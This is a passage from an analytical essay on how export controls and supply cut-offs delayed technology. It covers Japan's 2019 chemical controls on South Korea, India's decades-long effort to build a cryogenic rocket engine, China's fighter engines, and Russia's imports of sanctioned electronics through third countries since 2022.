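This stopped short of an outright ban. The Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* describes it as tighter administrative procedures and the suggestion, or threat, that a real cut-off might follow. The threat looked serious because industry sources thought getting a licence might take three months or more.

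| Material | Use | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | After July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning silicon wafers | 32%, or about 42% on a narrower customs code | Imports from Japan down 87% within a year |
| Photoresist | Light-sensitive coating for printing circuit patterns | 88% | Brief dip in Japanese sales, then recovery; new supply from Belgium |
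| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible displays | 21%, on a code that includes uncontrolled products | No visible change |

The 2018 shares come from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024), except for the 42%, which is calculated from trade values in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019). The shares understate South Korea's dependence on Japan because customs codes combine special grades with ordinary ones. Makioka and Zhang also report that Japanese firms supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imports of two of the three materials, evidently the photoresist and the polyimide.

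### Replacing hydrogen fluoride

Hydrogen fluoride is a common chemical, made by treating the mineral fluorspar with sulphuric acid, and China is the largest producer. The crude product contains traces of arsenic, phosphorus and other elements that can ruin a chip. Japanese firms made less than 5% of the world's hydrogen fluoride, but they bought crude material from China, purified it and, according to Japanese press reports, supplied 70% of what the world's chipmakers used for etching. Switching suppliers also takes time and money, because a chipmaker has to test a new supplier's product before relying on it.

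South Korean companies immediately began looking for other suppliers. Within two weeks LG Display was testing hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan, and the memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix were asking the Korean producer Foosung for more. Imports from Taiwan and the United States jumped in the same quarter. On 2 January 2020, six months after the Japanese announcement, the South Korean government said that a Korean company, Soulbrain, could mass-produce the liquid at the extreme purity that chipmaking needs. By September 2020 Samsung had announced that it was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production. Imports from Japan fell from $5.29 million in June 2019 to $680,000 a year later, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* (2020).

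Makioka and Zhang measured how much of the fall to attribute to the control. They compared the change in Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea with the change in exports of similar products and in exports to other countries. To see whether chance could explain the result, they ran the calculation 1,000 more times, each time pretending that some other product or destination had been the target. Their model works in logarithms, so an estimate β means a proportional change of e^β − 1. For the third quarter of 2019 β was −3.44:

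e^(−3.44) − 1 ≈ −0.968

Exports were therefore about 97% lower than they would otherwise have been. The effect was still there in 2021.

Yet Japan had approved some shipments of hydrogen fluoride by the end of August 2019, eight weeks after the rule took effect. *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) finds that Japan applied no export restrictions in practice, and that the announcement alone was enough to change what South Korean chipmakers did. Makioka and Zhang put more weight on the strict examination that hydrogen fluoride receives because it can also be used to make chemical weapons. Strict licensing can explain the first months, but it explains 2021 less well, because buyers who had spent money on testing new suppliers had little reason to come back by then. In 2019, people in the industry had told Goodman and colleagues that, even with licences, importers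 would be very uncomfortable depending on a procedure that might change with the political mood.

### Why the photoresist was different

The controlled photoresist was a kind made for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. It made up less than 1% of its customs category by weight and cost between $3,500 and $4,400 a kilogram, compared with an average of about $150 for all photoresist from Japan.

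Samsung got round the Japanese control almost immediately by buying from a plant in Belgium, which belonged to a joint venture between IMEC, a Belgian research centre, and JSR, a Japanese chemical company. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose by 947% in the third quarter of 2019, though Belgium had supplied less than 1% of the total in 2018. The price per kilogram rose much more than the quantity did, which suggests that the plant had begun to send the expensive EUV grade.

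Japan approved the first photoresist sales in early August 2019 and in December allowed three-year bulk licences for some of them. South Korea's overall purchases from Japan hardly changed. South Korea found a substitute for the photoresist within weeks. Replacing the hydrogen fluoride took six to fourteen months, but that substitute was more lasting. Korean firms could learn to purify a common chemical, and they had a large home market for it. Few companies could make EUV photoresist, and a second plant owned by one of them covered the immediate need but did not end South Korea's dependence.

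### Whether chip output fell

A market analyst quoted by ITIF (2020) thought at the time that the dispute might cut South Korea's 2020 GDP by as much as 2.6%. Goodman and colleagues expected Korean chipmakers to lose much more in the short run than the Japanese suppliers.

A year later, Asia Business Daily reported in a headline that no major damage had come to light. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korean chip exports fell relative to other exports in the last quarter of 2019, but they call the evidence inconclusive because demand for memory chips was falling worldwide. According to Goodman and colleagues, the three leading memory makers all reported sales more than 30% below the previous year's.

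In the third quarter of 2019, Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands were 98.6% lower than expected, and those from Germany 97.4% lower. Makioka and Zhang suggest that Korean firms postponed purchases because they weren't sure they could get the chemicals to run the machines. Exports of this equipment to China, where Samsung and SK Hynix have factories, rose more than eightfold, perhaps because the companies were moving some production there. I would treat these estimates cautiously. Chipmakers buy a small number of very expensive machines, so one quarter without a delivery can produce a very large drop, and a memory slump is also a reason to postpone buying them.

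No public evidence shows that a South Korean factory stopped for lack of any of the three chemicals. The delay to South Korea's chip production was therefore close to zero, although its companies and government paid to avoid one. In August 2019 the government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to support domestic production of 100 strategic materials and components, and in 2020 it expanded the list to 338.

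### What it cost Japan

The trade data show no significant drop in Japan's total exports of hydrogen fluoride, and Makioka and Zhang conclude that the controls did not reduce Japanese output of semiconductor-related products. Japan's sales of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose, and South Korea's imports of it from the United States rose at the same time. Some of those imports may have been Japanese material resold through the United States, a simple form of the third-country resale that Russia later relied on, though the customs figures cannot confirm this.

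Individual Japanese companies did worse. Makioka and Zhang collected the accounts of four that make the materials, including Morita Chemical Industries. The parent firms' sales fell by 2.6% in 2019, 2.3% in 2020 and 10.3% in 2021. Sales by their subsidiaries in South Korea were 56% higher in 2019–21 than in the three years before, while those of four Korean competitors were 39% higher. One of the competitors, ENF Technology, had been importing hydrogen fluoride from Morita. Makioka and Zhang treat these figures as only suggestive, because the samples are tiny, the pandemic fell within the period, and the Korean firms were growing before 2019. The figures are consistent with the prediction by Goodman and colleagues that Korean chipmakers would have a lasting incentive to buy less from Japan. Tokyo lifted the special licensing of the three chemicals in March 2023, after relations improved.

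Japan had itself been the target nine years earlier. In September 2010 its coast guard detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and within weeks Japanese traders reported that China had stopped shipping them rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China denied imposing a ban, and some economists who later examined Japanese import figures doubted that there had been one. Any stoppage was short, as shipments were back to normal by about the end of November. But China mined well over 90% of the world's rare earths and was also cutting its export quotas for all countries, so Japan had no other large supplier. Prices of several of the metals rose many times over by the middle of 2011. Japanese buyers used less and drew on stocks, and the government helped to finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, whose processing plant in Malaysia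 began production in 2013. South Korea was able to mass-produce its own hydrogen fluoride after six months because it could buy the crude material from China and only had to learn to purify it. Japan needed both a mine and a refinery, and more than a decade later it still bought over half of its rare earths from China.

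## Learning to build what cannot be bought: India's cryogenic rocket engine

India had far more to learn than South Korea's chemical firms did. In January 1991, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract to buy a rocket engine that only a few countries could make, along with the knowledge of how to build it. ISRO lost access to the engine in the early 1990s. It first launched a satellite successfully with an engine of its own on 5 January 2014, 23 years after signing the contract.

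### What a cryogenic upper stage does

The communications satellites that India wanted to launch orbit 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation. A rocket reaches that height in stages, dropping each one when its fuel runs out. The last, or upper, stage is itself cargo for the stages below it, so its fuel has to deliver a lot of speed for its weight. The speed a stage adds is

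Δv = v × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)

where *v* is the speed of the exhaust, *m₀* the total mass at ignition and *m₁* the mass left when the fuel is gone. The Wire's *Why ISRO's New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget* puts the exhaust speed at 3.42 kilometres per second for the storable liquids in India's older engines and 4.55 for hydrogen burned with oxygen.

Suppose an upper stage weighs 15 tonnes at ignition, satellite included, and has to add 5 kilometres per second. With the older fuel, 15 ÷ e^(5/3.42), or about 3.5 tonnes, is left after the burn; with hydrogen, 15 ÷ e^(5/4.55), or 5 tonnes, is left. If the empty stage weighs 2.5 tonnes in both cases, the satellite can weigh 1 tonne with the older fuel and 2.5 tonnes with hydrogen. The real advantage is somewhat smaller because hydrogen needs bigger, heavier tanks.

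Hydrogen becomes liquid only at −253 °C and oxygen at about −183 °C, so engineers call engines that burn them cryogenic. Ordinary metals turn brittle at those temperatures. Liquid hydrogen leaks through tiny gaps, and because it has about a fourteenth of the density of water, the pumps have to move a large volume at very high speed. In a turbopump, a turbine driven by hot gas turns a pump full of liquid hydrogen, with bearings and seals between them. Parts that fit at room temperature shrink by different amounts when cold, and engineers find out whether the gaps are right by running the pump.

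Much of this skill is therefore hard to write down. A drawing gives a part's dimensions and alloy, but the people who make it also know how to join the metal without weakening it, which faults are harmless, and what a pump does just before it fails. Scholars call this tacit knowledge. Newcomers usually learn it by working beside experienced people, and otherwise have to learn it through their own failures.

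### India's search for a seller

According to Frontline, an Indian news magazine, a team of seven started studying cryogenic engines in 1971 and built a small one that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, but ISRO closed the project after 1974. At the time, ISRO was learning to make a French engine, the Viking, which used storable fuel, and about 35 of its engineers put 100 man-years into the Viking in France. Towards the end of the Viking negotiations, the French company also offered its hydrogen engine, the HM-7, for 10 million rupees. ISRO declined because it did not want to divert staff.

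By the late 1980s ISRO needed a cryogenic engine for a new rocket, the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV). Based on other countries' experience, it estimated that developing one from scratch would take about 15 years, compared with six using imported technology. Japan refused to sell, and talks with the United States failed. France asked for 10 billion rupees, a thousand times its earlier price, and India's finance ministry turned it down.

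The Soviet Union offered a lower price, and in January 1991 its commercial space agency, Glavkosmos, agreed to supply two finished upper stages and the technology to make more for 2.35 billion rupees, about $128 million. ISRO dropped its own engine design, the C12, and planned to replace the Soviet stage later with an identical one made in India.

### Missiles and the limits of the fear

The Missile Technology Control Regime, the suppliers' agreement on rockets and missiles, covers any liquid-fuel rocket engine with a total impulse of 1,100 kilonewton-seconds or more. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time. The engine ISRO wanted gave about 73.5 kilonewtons for 720 seconds:

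73.5 × 720 ≈ 52,900 kilonewton-seconds

This is 48 times the limit. An ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, had warned that the deal would bring sanctions and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure. "No one in ISRO was willing to listen to me", he later told the journalist Gopal Raj, according to an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week.

The United States had changed its law in November 1990 to require sanctions for such sales. On 11 May 1992 it barred Glavkosmos and ISRO for two years from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States and winning American government contracts (State Department, *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992). India said the engines were for communications satellites. The department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, replied that "there's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful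 purposes" (Scherr, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*, 1992).

A missile has to be ready at short notice, and nobody can keep one standing full of liquid hydrogen. Early American and Soviet long-range missiles burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, but both countries replaced them with types that could stay fuelled. No country has fielded a missile that burns liquid hydrogen. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, acknowledged that cryogenic engines take a long time to prepare for launch, but said the United States was mainly worried about the technology that came with them, some of which could help in building long-range missiles.

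That worry had some basis. The first stage of the Agni missile, which India tested in 1989, came from a satellite launcher, although The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) calls India's missile and space programmes entirely separate. Ghoshal, in *India's GSLV Mark III*, argues that a cryogenic missile would have made little sense for a country that already had long-range solid-fuel ones. This argument fits 2014 better than 1992, when India's only long-range missile was a test vehicle. Still, India developed its later missiles without the Russian technology. In April 2012 it tested a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, 21 months before its cryogenic engine first worked in flight.

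### Engines without the know-how

An American offer to Russia ended the deal after sanctions had failed to do so. The Clinton administration threatened more penalties but also offered to let Russia launch American satellites on its rockets. In July 1993 Russia agreed to freeze and renegotiate the contract. It could still ship some engines, but not the know-how and equipment for making them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian negotiators, told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India, as India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reported. His figure for the Indian contract was nearly three times the price in Indian accounts.

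Under the new terms ISRO got four flight-worthy stages and two mock-ups for the original 2.35 billion rupees, and could buy three more stages for $3 million each. At that price the first four stages would have cost $12 million, under a tenth of the contract. Some of the rest presumably paid for design work, since Glavkosmos made the stage specially for India. Russia then asked to be paid in dollars instead of rupees, which roughly doubled the cost to about $200 million, according to Flight International.

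ISRO's chairman, U.R. Rao, said in 1993 that the Russians had already sent some data and drawings, and that India would have its own engine by 1997. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) recounts that ISRO's scientists privately said it would take at least ten years. According to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*, the government approved 3.35 billion rupees ($108 million) for an Indian copy of the Russian engine in April 1994 and told parliament that testing would take place by the end of 1998.

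### Learning by testing

ISRO had to build much of what it needed, including plants for liquid hydrogen and oxygen. It bought the special metals from Russia by 1996 and later learned to make them in India. It imported a large furnace to join the walls of the engine's cooling channels by the Russian method, and gave up one that an Indian laboratory had developed.

The first complete Indian engine ran on 16 February 2000. Operators stopped the test after 13.7 seconds because of a fire, which destroyed the engine. The second engine failed to ignite at its first attempt, so the engineers changed the type of igniter. It passed in February 2002, after a series of nine tests. On 15 November 2007 a complete stage fired on the ground for 720 seconds, as long as it would burn in flight.

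The first flight took place on 15 April 2010. The main engine lit, but a small pump that feeds it with liquid hydrogen ran normally for only 0.9 seconds and then stopped. An earlier 720-second run on the ground had not exposed the fault. Clark (2010), in *India blames April rocket mishap on third stage pump*, put the cost of the flight at $70.6 million. ISRO ran about 35 more ground tests. According to a government answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, it changed the material of the pump's bearing housing and adjusted tolerances and seal clearances, details that an experienced maker would have settled years before.

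ISRO called off a launch planned for August 2013 because of a fuel leak in the second stage, which does not use hydrogen. The flight on 5 January 2014 put a 1,982-kilogram satellite into the intended orbit. By then, according to Frontline, ISRO had fired seven main engines in nearly 40 tests, for a total of about 8,000 seconds.

Even after the engine succeeded, the same hydrogen pump malfunctioned again on a flight in 2021, this time because a leaking valve had let the tank pressure fall, according to ISRO's *GSLV-F10/EOS-03 Mission Failure*.

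### Three ways to count the delay

| Capability | Expected date | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher flying with imported engines | 1995–96, ISRO's target of 1990 | April 2001 | 5 to 6 years |
| First flight of an Indian engine | January 1997, six years after the contract | April 2010, failed | 13 years |
| First success of an Indian engine | January 1997 | January 2014 | 17 years |
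| First success, measured against other countries' 8 to 10 years | 2002–04, counting from April 1994 | January 2014 | 10 to 12 years |

The American pressure explains only part of the wait for the imported engines. Twenty-two months passed between the sanctions and March 1994, when Russia agreed to sell finished engines. Flight International then gave 1998 as the date of the first launch, two to three years behind the original plan. The launch slipped further, to 2001, after the dispute was over. Glavkosmos delivered late, and ISRO's test site was not ready in time, so ISRO had to pay for tests in Russia. Furniss reported that the 2001 flight fell slightly short because the Russian engine cut off 12 seconds early.

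The 17-year figure depends on ISRO's belief that it could master a transferred engine in six years, and its forecasts were poor. Even the scientists' private estimate of at least ten years from 1993 was half the actual time. If the six-year estimate was also half the time needed, India would have had its engine in 2003 with Russian help, and the denial delayed it by about 11 years.

The Space Review's *GSLV Mark III* says other countries needed eight to ten years on average to develop a cryogenic engine, but it does not name the countries or say when their projects began. ISRO's own estimate from other countries' experience in the 1980s was 15 years. India took almost 20 years from the start of its project in 1994, about five years longer than ISRO's estimate.

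### Other causes of the delay

Money was probably not the main obstacle. Almost half of India's $330 million space budget for 1995–96 went to the new launcher, according to Flight International, and The Space Review's 2014 article attributes the difficulty to the technology itself rather than to money or leadership. Still, more money might have paid for more test engines. India's next and larger cryogenic engine, the CE-20, went through more than 200 tests, by The Wire's count, before its successful first flight in June 2017. That count may not cover the same kinds of test as the count for the earlier engine.

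In late 1994, months after the project began, police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led ISRO's cryogenic engine work, on espionage charges. Investigators and courts later found the case against him false, and in 2018 India's Supreme Court awarded him compensation. He had also worked on the French engine, so the project lost experience that drawings cannot supply. Nobody has estimated how many months his arrest delayed the project, but it cannot explain a pump failure 15 years later.

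ISRO's choice of design may have mattered more. The C12 was to use a gas generator cycle, which throws away the gas that drives the pumps. The Russian engine used staged combustion, which sends that gas to the main chamber and wastes less fuel. Staged combustion is harder to develop because the parts depend on one another, so engineers can test fewer of them separately. ISRO copied the Russian engine to save time and reduce risk, then went back to the simpler cycle for the CE-20. Frontline questioned whether the route "via Moscow" had been the best one. If ISRO had kept to the C12 and its late-1980s estimate of 15 years was right, it would have had an engine in about 2003.

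By flying the imported stages, ISRO also learned how the whole rocket behaved. India had flown five of them by the time its own engine was ready to fly, and a sixth followed in December 2010, though Frontline counts only two of the six flights as successes. Two of the four failures came from the Russian stage and two from Indian booster engines. The seven stages cost about 4 billion rupees in total, according to the Lok Sabha's *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010).

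The delay also meant that India kept paying foreign companies to launch its heavier satellites. The state auditor, CAG, found that even after the 2014 success, India still had to do this for satellites above 3,000 kilograms. In 2017, a rocket with the CE-20 engine carried a satellite of 3,136 kilograms.

### China's jet engines

China's fighter engines followed a similar course. After the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989, the United States and the European Community stopped selling arms to China, which cut it off from Western military engines. China bought from Russia instead, receiving its first Su-27 fighters in 1992, about three years into the embargo, and later buying AL-31 engines for its own J-10 fighter. Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 in the mid-1990s but kept supplying the engines.

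China had started work on a comparable engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s, before the embargo. The engine reached fighters in useful numbers only around 2010, and early ones were unreliable. The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, flew in 2011 and entered service in 2017 with Russian engines. By 2021 China was showing it publicly with Chinese engines. China was therefore delayed by about three years in using a modern engine, but took 25 years or more to make a dependable one.

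The embargo does not explain all of that. In 1975 Britain sold China a licence to make the Rolls-Royce Spey, a military jet engine, along with drawings and training. China did not have a fully domestic version in service until the early 2000s, partly because it shelved the project for years. The hardest parts of a fighter engine to make are the turbine blades, which work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Each blade is usually a single crystal of alloy with fine cooling passages inside, and it has to last for hundreds or thousands of hours. A country can take apart and measure a foreign blade and still not know how to cast good ones in large numbers.

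The Spey is a reason to doubt that Russian know-how would have given India an engine in six years.

### What makes a long delay likely

Most importantly, much of the skill of building a cryogenic engine can be learned only by testing. India's engineers had Russian drawings, Russian metals and finished Russian engines, and still needed two decades. Each failure took months or years to diagnose and correct, and a country that builds only a few engines gets few chances to learn. Manufacturers that mass-produce cheap goods learn much faster.

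The length of the delay also depends on whether a country can use weaker technology instead. India could build its PARAM supercomputer in three years because enough slow processors can do the work of a fast one. Adding more ordinary rocket engines, however, does not raise their exhaust speed to that of a hydrogen engine. A fighter with a weaker engine still flies, but it is a worse fighter however many of them a country has.

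A technology can be denied to a country when it has few suppliers. In 1993 the United States had to win over only Russia, because Japan had refused to sell and France had asked too high a price. Persuading Russia became expensive, and it stopped only the transfer of know-how, since Russia went on selling finished engines. Such sales let the buyer use a technology sooner but may slow its efforts to make its own, because a working import makes them less urgent. Chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies have restricted since 2018, also have few suppliers and require a great deal of unwritten skill.

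Experience with one engine carries over only partly to the next. India is still developing the SE-2000, which burns kerosene with liquid oxygen, the combination its team of seven tried in the 1970s. The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO's semi-cryogenic rocket engines* (2026) reports that the engine may not be ready for several more years, and that India may again buy engines from Russia.

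## Buying through third countries: Russia since 2022

In 1993 the United States kept the know-how for a rocket engine from India by persuading one seller. The embargo on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was far wider and covered goods that thousands of firms trade worldwide, including the ordinary chips in cars and washing machines. Russia's imports of these goods collapsed within weeks, but Chinese suppliers and re-exporters in several countries restored much of the flow before the end of the year, often at higher prices. The loss of the Taiwanese factories that made Russian-designed processors has lasted much longer.

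### Controls on civilian buyers

The American controls took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, under BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). They required a licence for anything in categories 3 to 9 of the Commerce Control List, according to the National Law Review's *US Export Controls* (2022). Those categories range from electronics and computers to ships and aircraft, and include ordinary microprocessors that most civilian buyers in Russia could previously import freely. BIS also wrote two foreign direct product rules for Russia, which extended the licence requirement to goods made in other countries with American technology.

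The stated aim of the export controls was to cut Russia off from "items that it needs to project power and fulfill its strategic ambitions". *BIS Imposes Export Control Measures Relating to Russia* (2022), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, lists the defence, aerospace and maritime industries as the primary targets.

Since 2014 the European Union had banned dual-use exports to Russia only if they were for military use or a military buyer. On 25 February 2022 the Council of the European Union adopted a regulation that extended the ban to civilian buyers, with few exceptions, and added a list of advanced technology that included some chips. On 15 March the EU banned exports of luxury goods to Russia, typically those costing more than €300, including expensive smartphones. According to *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), EU restrictions covered all or part of 2,182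 product codes, about 40% of the total, by December 2022. Japan restricted exports of a list of goods that included semiconductors from 18 March. Britain, South Korea and Taiwan also joined the restrictions, but China and Turkey did not.

### Parts found in missiles and drones

Ukrainian investigators took apart the Russian weapons they recovered and recorded the foreign parts. The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics examined data on almost 2,800 of these parts for the joint study *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan used battlefield finds to draw up a shared list of goods that customs officers, banks and exporters should watch most closely. BIS published 38 product codes in July 2023 and had extended the list to 50 by February 2024.

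BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) ranks the codes in tiers. Tier 1 consists of four codes for integrated circuits, which Russia needs for its guided weapons and mostly cannot make itself. BIS says that goods in the first two tiers also have extensive commercial uses. The codes are also broad. The one for processors and controllers covers chips for toys as well as servers, so a shipment under that code is only a reason to look more closely.

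### The fall and the recovery

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers have to estimate its imports. Some add up the exports to Russia that other countries report. Others use unofficially obtained records of individual shipments through Russian customs, which are incomplete after 2023.

Both methods show that imports collapsed in the spring of 2022. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a KSE Institute series based on partner countries' figures, shows that imports of the 50 kinds of goods fell to well under half their pre-invasion average. Countries outside the embargo also sold less at first. The Bank of Finland (2022) found in August that technology imports had fallen substantially from nearly all major exporters, including China, Malaysia, Vietnam and Mexico.

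Trade recovered sooner than that snapshot suggested. Using monthly data, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, show that Chinese and Turkish exports to Russia dipped in March and April, then rose well above their earlier level. By the summer, exports from both countries exceeded their earlier trend, especially for sanctioned goods.

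Estimates of how complete the recovery was differ. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, a working paper by Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts Russia's imports of high-priority goods in 2023 at $12.5 billion, only 2% below the pre-invasion level. The KSE Institute's 2026 figures, which Hilgenstock also worked on, show total imports down by more than half for an extended period.

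Much of the gap probably comes from incomplete partner figures. Governments under American pressure have a reason to hide their exports to Russia, and Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that partner figures miss a meaningful part of the trade, apparently most of all from China and Hong Kong. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures. The Russian records are therefore probably more reliable for 2023. Only partner figures are available for 2024 and 2025, so it would be hard to tell a real decline since 2023 from better concealment.

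In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider set of goods, covering bans by 35 countries. They compared changes in imports of a banned product from a particular country with changes in imports that nobody had banned. To take an invented example, if banned imports fall from 100 to 40 while comparable unbanned ones fall from 100 to 90, the ban accounts for a drop of about 56%, because 40 ÷ 90 is 0.44. They estimated an actual drop of 55% after the start of the war, which had reached nearly 72% by December 2023. Including purchases through other countries, total imports of the banned products fell by 27%, so rerouting and substitution made up for about half of the loss.

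The 27% and Bruegel's 2% may both be right. Bruegel's figure covers only the goods that Russia's weapons makers wanted most, and it is not adjusted for the extra demand the war created.

### The countries in between

The Bruegel paper also has figures on where high-priority goods came from, which bne IntelliNews reports in *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*.

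| Country that shipped the goods to Russia | Share in 2021 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries, directly | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% |

China's share has since risen further, to about 75 to 85% in partner countries' figures, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026), the July edition of the KSE series. The edition's data run into late 2025.

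Central Asia and the Caucasus mattered less than is often assumed. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share a customs union with Russia, and European goods can reach them overland through Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov compared European exports of sanctioned goods to these countries with exports of other goods, exports to the rest of the world, and exports before the invasion. They found an extra rise of 25 to 45% in exports of sanctioned goods, beginning in April 2022.

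Until 2021, the exports that European countries reported sending to the three countries nearly matched the arrivals those countries recorded. In 2022 the ratio of recorded arrivals to reported exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and over $2 billion of goods went missing in each of 2022 and 2023. About half of the abnormal European exports to the three countries disappeared this way, most likely in Russia. After the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, the excess of sanctioned goods over others began to shrink.

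Trade through third countries offset only about a tenth of the fall in direct European exports of sanctioned goods. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the work, puts the share at less than 10% overall but above 50% for many individual products, so third countries can be the main route for a particular part even though they replace little of the trade overall.

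Trade can also move in and out of a country within months. In a typical month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of cameras, navigation equipment and electronic components in Tier 3.A from India. By August 2024 the monthly figure was $137 million, second only to China's. Risinger and colleagues recount that the US Treasury reportedly wrote to Indian banks that July to warn them against handling such payments, and by September the trade had fallen back to $7 million. A US order of December 2023 had given the Treasury power to punish foreign banks that served Russia's military industry. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, reported in 2025 that indirect trade was shifting to China and Hong Kong as officials looked more closely at Turkey, the Emirates and the former Soviet states.

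### Western goods or Chinese replacements

A chip that reaches Russia through Hong Kong may be a rerouted American design or a Chinese substitute. The difference affects how well the embargo worked, because a Western original performs exactly as before, while a substitute may not.

Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs forms, which give both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. Imports of banned products from countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150%, and almost all of the increase was in goods made outside the country that shipped them. About two-thirds were made in countries that had banned their export. Egorov and colleagues found much less substitution by goods made in friendly countries.

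*Decision to leave* classifies goods by the trademark on each customs record and reaches a different result. Direct sales of Western brands fell by about 70%. For sanctioned industrial and dual-use goods, sales of the same brands through neutral traders offset about a fifth of the loss. Brands from neutral countries offset a further 23% for dual-use goods and 39% for industrial ones. The two studies disagree partly because they define Western goods differently. A phone that an American company designs, a Chinese factory assembles and a Hong Kong trader ships is Western in the trademark study but Chinese in the other. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

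Based on the KSE figures, whether Russia switched to Chinese goods or kept getting Western ones through third countries seems to depend on the product. Chinese makers had replaced nearly all Western supply of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, by 2023, and 95% of reported exports came from China in 2025. Hong Kong took over as the source of processors and other integrated circuits, which Risinger and Hilgenstock read as a sign that those goods were still mostly Western.

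| Tier | Main contents | Supply since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong is now the largest source, but sells far less than Dutch suppliers used to |
| 2 | Radio, satellite navigation and network equipment, capacitors | Mostly China, with some extra network equipment going to Russia's customs-union partners |
| 3.A | Transistors, cameras, navigation equipment | Mostly China, with a brief surge from India in 2024 |
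| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced much Western supply; probably little overall decline |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | China's share is up, at high prices |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports are above their prewar level, mostly from China |

The embargo has been most effective against the integrated circuits on the list. Russian buyers seem to have expected it, as their imports of these chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. The embargo has been least effective against machine tools, the only tier whose imports have grown, even though coalition countries supplied the overwhelming majority of them before the invasion. A factory can also use a lathe for many years.

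Consumer goods returned quickly too. One American electronics brand had sold almost everything to Russia through a trading company in Ireland. After the brand's owner withdrew, the number of product types arriving fell from about 60 to about 10, mainly phones, computers and accessories. By the end of 2022 it was back above 40, and the value of imports had nearly recovered, through traders in Hong Kong, the Emirates, Turkey and elsewhere. Across all brands, imports fell furthest where the company had announced a complete withdrawal. Traders in neutral countries then handled a larger share of the remaining imports, so a company's decision to leave had a weaker effect than its announcement implied.

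### What Russia pays

Risinger and Hilgenstock define the premium as the extra that Russia pays compared with other buyers:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price others pay) − 1

The premium is calculated each month for each kind of product, with extreme prices capped, and then averaged with weights for quantity. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much as China's other customers did, a premium of about 300%. The premium over the world market, averaged over all of Russia's suppliers, stayed below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined.

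These figures can both be true because they compare Russia's price with different baselines. If, hypothetically, a Chinese factory charged most customers $1 for a bearing and Russia $4, while the world average price was $3, Russia's premium would be 300% over the factory's usual price and 33% over the world average. A higher price may also reflect better quality, which could explain why Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes.

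The trademark study better isolates the cost of using a middleman because it compares Western and neutral brands of the same product in the same month. Prices rose about 25% more for the Western brands. These brands made up about 35% of Russia's imports, so the extra cost averages roughly 9% across all imports.

### Missile and drone output

Shortages hurt Russian weapons makers for a while. American officials told the New York Times in September 2023 that the controls had slowed missile production for at least six months, but that output had begun to recover by the end of 2022 and had since passed its prewar level. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Russia made 56 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2021 and more than 400 in 2023. After the war began, Russia also set up its first factory for Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones, in Tatarstan. Ukrainian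 military intelligence estimated the output of such drones at more than 2,000 a month in 2025.

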